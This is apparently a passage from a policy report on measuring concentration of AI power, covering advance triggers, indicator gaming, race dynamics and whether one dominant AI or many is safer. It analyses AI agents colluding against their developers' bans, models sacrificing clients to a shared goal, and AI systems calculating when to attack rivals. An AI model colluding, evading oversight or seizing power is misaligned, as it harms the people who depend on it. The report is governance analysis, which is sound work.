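Faster indicators can ease this problem. Satellite images show data centres months before they open. Anthropic, as a listed company, now has to publish its accounts, and Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra in the month of its release. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could shorten the delay further if they are allowed to share what they see. Otherwise the agency has to shorten the plan's 18 months, for example by drafting legislation and hiring inspectors in advance.

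### How to set a trigger in advance

A trigger consists of an indicator, a level, a duration and an action. Setting all four in advance makes it harder for people who dislike the action to explain away the reading that triggers it.

AI companies already use something similar for dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises burdensome safeguards once its models reach a "tripwire" capability. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a warning method from intelligence agencies. It separates indicators, which are possible signs of trouble, from indications, which are documented cases. Technical staff and executives agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. Both schemes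 concern what AI systems do rather than how many parties control them.

Antitrust law is the nearest existing model for a rule on concentration. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, explains that merger guidelines set levels of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above which a merger draws scrutiny. This rule has an indicator, a level and an action. It needs no duration because the merger itself prompts the review.

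The table gives one possible trigger, set at an illustrative level, for each kind of signal. The agency is still following its plan for many agents, and each action prepares it for a more concentrated world without committing it to the plan for one agent.

| Signal | Indicator | Level | Duration | Action | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue | Largest developer's compute divided by the second largest's | At least 2 | Two yearly estimates in a row | Require every developer to report its compute quarterly | About 1.1 at the end of 2025 |
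| Capability gap | Runner-up's lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index | At least 6 months | One year | Require outside tests of the leader's unreleased models | Under 2 months in September |
| Open-weight models | Organisations that train large models from scratch and release them | 2 or fewer | One year | Stop relying on open models as a backup for public services | At least 7 |
| Similarity of models | Share of test negotiations in which models from three developers sacrifice their clients to a common goal | At least 5% | A second team gets the same result within six months | Stop using these models to audit each other | No known test |
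| Coordination of agents | Cases in which agents from different developers resume a joint activity that both developers have forbidden | 1 | Continues after both developers update their models | Cut the connections between those agents | No public case |

The actions for the compute and capability signals take few resources and mainly produce better information, so a false alarm is tolerable. Demanding the breakup of the leading developer would require much stronger evidence.

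The durations guard against noise. If measurement error pushes a reading over the level one time in five, two independent readings will both be wrong one time in 25. This helps less with compute estimates, because a bad guess about how Google divides its chips would probably distort both years' estimates in the same direction.

Before doing anything expensive, an agency should also find out why a reading crossed the level. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since what matters is why it rose. A compute ratio of 2 would be more worrying if the leader had signed an exclusive contract for most new production than if the runner-up had rented out chips it didn't need.

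Triggers work badly against sudden changes. Stead and Hobbs distinguish gaps in access to AI that open gradually, rapidly (for example, through recursive self-improvement) or instantaneously. Someone who hacked a leading system, made it secretly loyal to them or seized it by force would have its powers at once, and a trigger with a one-year wait would be useless. Only precautions already in place can help, such as strong security and regular checks for secret loyalties.

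### Proposals for tracking AI power

Researchers have proposed ways to measure the distribution of AI power, but no published scheme appears to tie a level of concentration among AI developers to an agreed response.

The most developed proposal is *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which would combine several dimensions of power into one indicator, including an actor's resources, how it influences others, which of others' actions it can affect, and how much more likely it makes those actions. This is broader than counting chips or revenue, so a developer with modest resources might score highly if a government could not function without its models.

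A panel of researchers, companies, officials and civil-society groups would decide what goes into the index. The panel would use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one, so that dominant personalities have less influence. Until the panel chooses the indicators and their weights, nobody can say what score should cause alarm.

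A single score would also be awkward as a trigger. The proposal itself warns that a badly built index can mislead policymakers and that reducing power to one number is a common mistake. For example, the index could rise because the leader's share of compute grew, even as its capability lead shrank. That combination counts slightly against a decisive lead, but an official who saw only the total would conclude the opposite. The separate triggers in the table avoid this problem but are harder to communicate.

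*AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measures for countries instead of companies. It draws an analogy with air power, which depends on a country's ability to design and field each new generation of aircraft. Its measures are a country's computing power for AI agents, its ability to keep pace with new generations of frontier models, the breadth of its capabilities over the last three generations, and the total number of frontier models it has produced. The last measure counts past successes, so it would be slow to show a country falling behind.

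### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast about AI competition can change how the competitors behave. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the assumptions that usually lie behind the case for racing, including that very powerful AI is feasible soon and that somebody else is racing or will race. Competitors are racing toward any AI strong enough to provide a decisive strategic advantage. A published reading that seemed to show the leader nearing such an advantage would therefore give others a reason to speed up.

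Speeding up does harm even if nobody wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time and money for alignment work. Otherwise responsible developers might cut corners because they fear that losing would be worse. Racing also encourages secrecy, which could widen the lead by making the leader harder to copy. But followers that race harder may catch up sooner, so racing could either widen or narrow the lead.

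A forecast of convergence can partly fulfil itself. Suppose the true probability of convergence is 20% plus half of the probability that people believe. If everyone believes 25%, they race enough to make the true probability 32.5%. If they then revise their belief to 32.5%, the true probability rises to about 36%. The process settles at 40%, where the believed and true probabilities match. Fear of a winner could also have the opposite effect, if it leads followers to unite against the leader. Nobody has measured how strong either reaction is.

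Confidence that a balance will last can weaken it, because the balance partly depends on people worrying about losing it. Followers that no longer feared the leader would have little reason to form coalitions or pay for defences. If published indices showed a close race for years, developers might spend less on security and governments might let emergency powers lapse. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, these changes would lengthen the follower's defence time and make a unipolar outcome more likely, even if the measured lag stayed the same.

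80,000 Hours warns that efforts to prevent concentration of power could backfire. If everyone thinks everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. Greater public control over AI companies could also make a power grab harder for a company but easier for officials. 80,000 Hours suggests working on audits and transparency, which are harder to misuse than a detailed account of how a small group could take over. The same reasoning favours publishing indicator readings without a step-by-step scenario for exploiting them.

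### Gaming and hiding the indicators

Once a reading has consequences, the companies it describes have a reason to change it. A leader with 2.1 times the runner-up's compute could get below the trigger of 2 by moving 5% of its chips to an affiliate it controls. It could also time its releases to keep its measured lead short. An open-weight developer could publish only small models without officially ending its open releases.

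A regulator can make this harder by counting affiliates together, checking company reports against satellite images and electricity use, and combining several indicators that are difficult to manipulate. It could also keep the exact trigger level secret, but then the public could not tell whether it had acted as promised.

Some concealment would be unrelated to the trigger. 80,000 Hours expects powerful people in companies and governments to obscure their actions, especially if they want power for themselves. It also points out that information about capabilities can be hard to share without leaking sensitive details. A sudden loss of data about the leading developer should therefore count as a signal, but a much weaker one than a documented lead.

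Accurate public data can be dangerous too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems less information about their rivals' capabilities, since a leader that is unsure of success is less likely to attack. In their model's earlier example, the leader had a 38% chance of winning if its rival was 60 days behind and 83% if it was 120 days behind. If the leader assigns 40% probability to the longer lag and the rest to the shorter one, it estimates its chance of winning at 56%. It holds back if failure would be bad enough that it attacks only when that chance is above 60%. If a published index then showed that its rival was 120 days behind, its estimate would rise to 83% and it would attack.

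Publication can also prevent an attack. If the same leader needed only a 50% chance of success, it would attack while unsure of the lag but hold back if the index showed a lag of 60 days. Whether secrecy is safer depends on how bad a failed attack would be for the leader, which analysts know even less about than the lag. A reasonable compromise would be to give detailed readings to several governments and auditors and only broad ones to the public, though a capable AI might find out the details anyway.

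### Which outcome is likelier, and which is better

The indicators are evidence about which outcome is more likely, not which is better, so people who agree on every reading may still want opposite outcomes.

Preparing for an outcome and steering toward one also depend on the probability in different ways. The payoff example covered preparation, where the best plan changes with the probability. For an action that steers:

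value of the action = change in the probability of convergence × (value of convergence − value of a stable balance)

An action that lowers the probability of convergence from 25% to 20% is worth as much as one that lowers it from 67% to 62%. Either action does good if a stable balance is better than convergence, and harm if it is worse. The current probability matters only indirectly, because influencing the outcome is probably easier before one side has a large lead.

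Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a multipolar outcome would be safer. They imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system wins, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many coexist, about 10% of them will share those values, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The danger of a multipolar outcome is a long and destructive war among AI systems, in which people would be bystanders.

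The strength of this argument depends on how well alignment works. Suppose a lasting war among AIs would be ruinous for people. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, and people would do well in half of the multipolar worlds that avoid such a war, many systems are better than one unless the risk of war exceeds 80%. If the chance of alignment is 90%, and people would do well in 95% of the peaceful multipolar worlds, one system is better once the risk exceeds about 5%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why progress in alignment could weaken the case for many systems.

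Several of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's recommendations follow from the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Engineers could find and patch a system's vulnerabilities before it has to defend itself. More AI projects would shorten the lag, but would also add competitors to any race. Limiting access to resources would slow both attack and defence, which helps the follower if defence is quicker than attack. They add that readers who think a single system would be safer can reverse the advice.

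Bostrom stresses that a singleton could solve problems that many independent powers might not. It could end arms races, which are costly even without a war, and stop a race to colonise space from wasting shared resources. It could prevent evolution from favouring ruthless successors. If people set one up before anyone gained a decisive lead, it could also share the benefits of AI more fairly than a state or company that had seized control.

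He also warns that a bad singleton could ruin a whole civilisation. Today a badly governed state may lose people to its neighbours, learn from them or fall behind them, but a singleton would have no neighbours. Trying to create one by force could be very dangerous, but so could trying to prevent one. His view that a singleton will probably form therefore doesn't imply that one should. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that a single winner is quite likely, but they recommend making one less likely.

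Racing matters much less to developers if the signals point to stable multipolarity than if they point to a single dominant AI. If the first developer to build advanced AI takes everything, second place is worthless and alignment has to work the first time. In a stable multipolar world, a developer that arrives a few months late loses some customers, and later systems can correct the faults of earlier ones. But that world could still go badly, because competition might gradually favour AI systems that devote no resources to human welfare. Anyone who fears a singleton also has an awkward reason to support racing, because even a developer that can't win shortens the leader's head start by staying close.

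80,000 Hours accepts that a sole AI developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities, but argues that the struggle to become that developer could raise the stakes and lead to reckless risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread power is automatically safe, because the consequences depend on accountability and on whether anyone can contest decisions.

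Some actions are worthwhile whichever outcome is better. Alignment audits make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals, whether the world has one leading developer or ten. Whistleblower protections help outsiders learn about a hidden lead and about dangerous shortcuts in a close race. An agency that can't decide which outcome to aim for could start with these.
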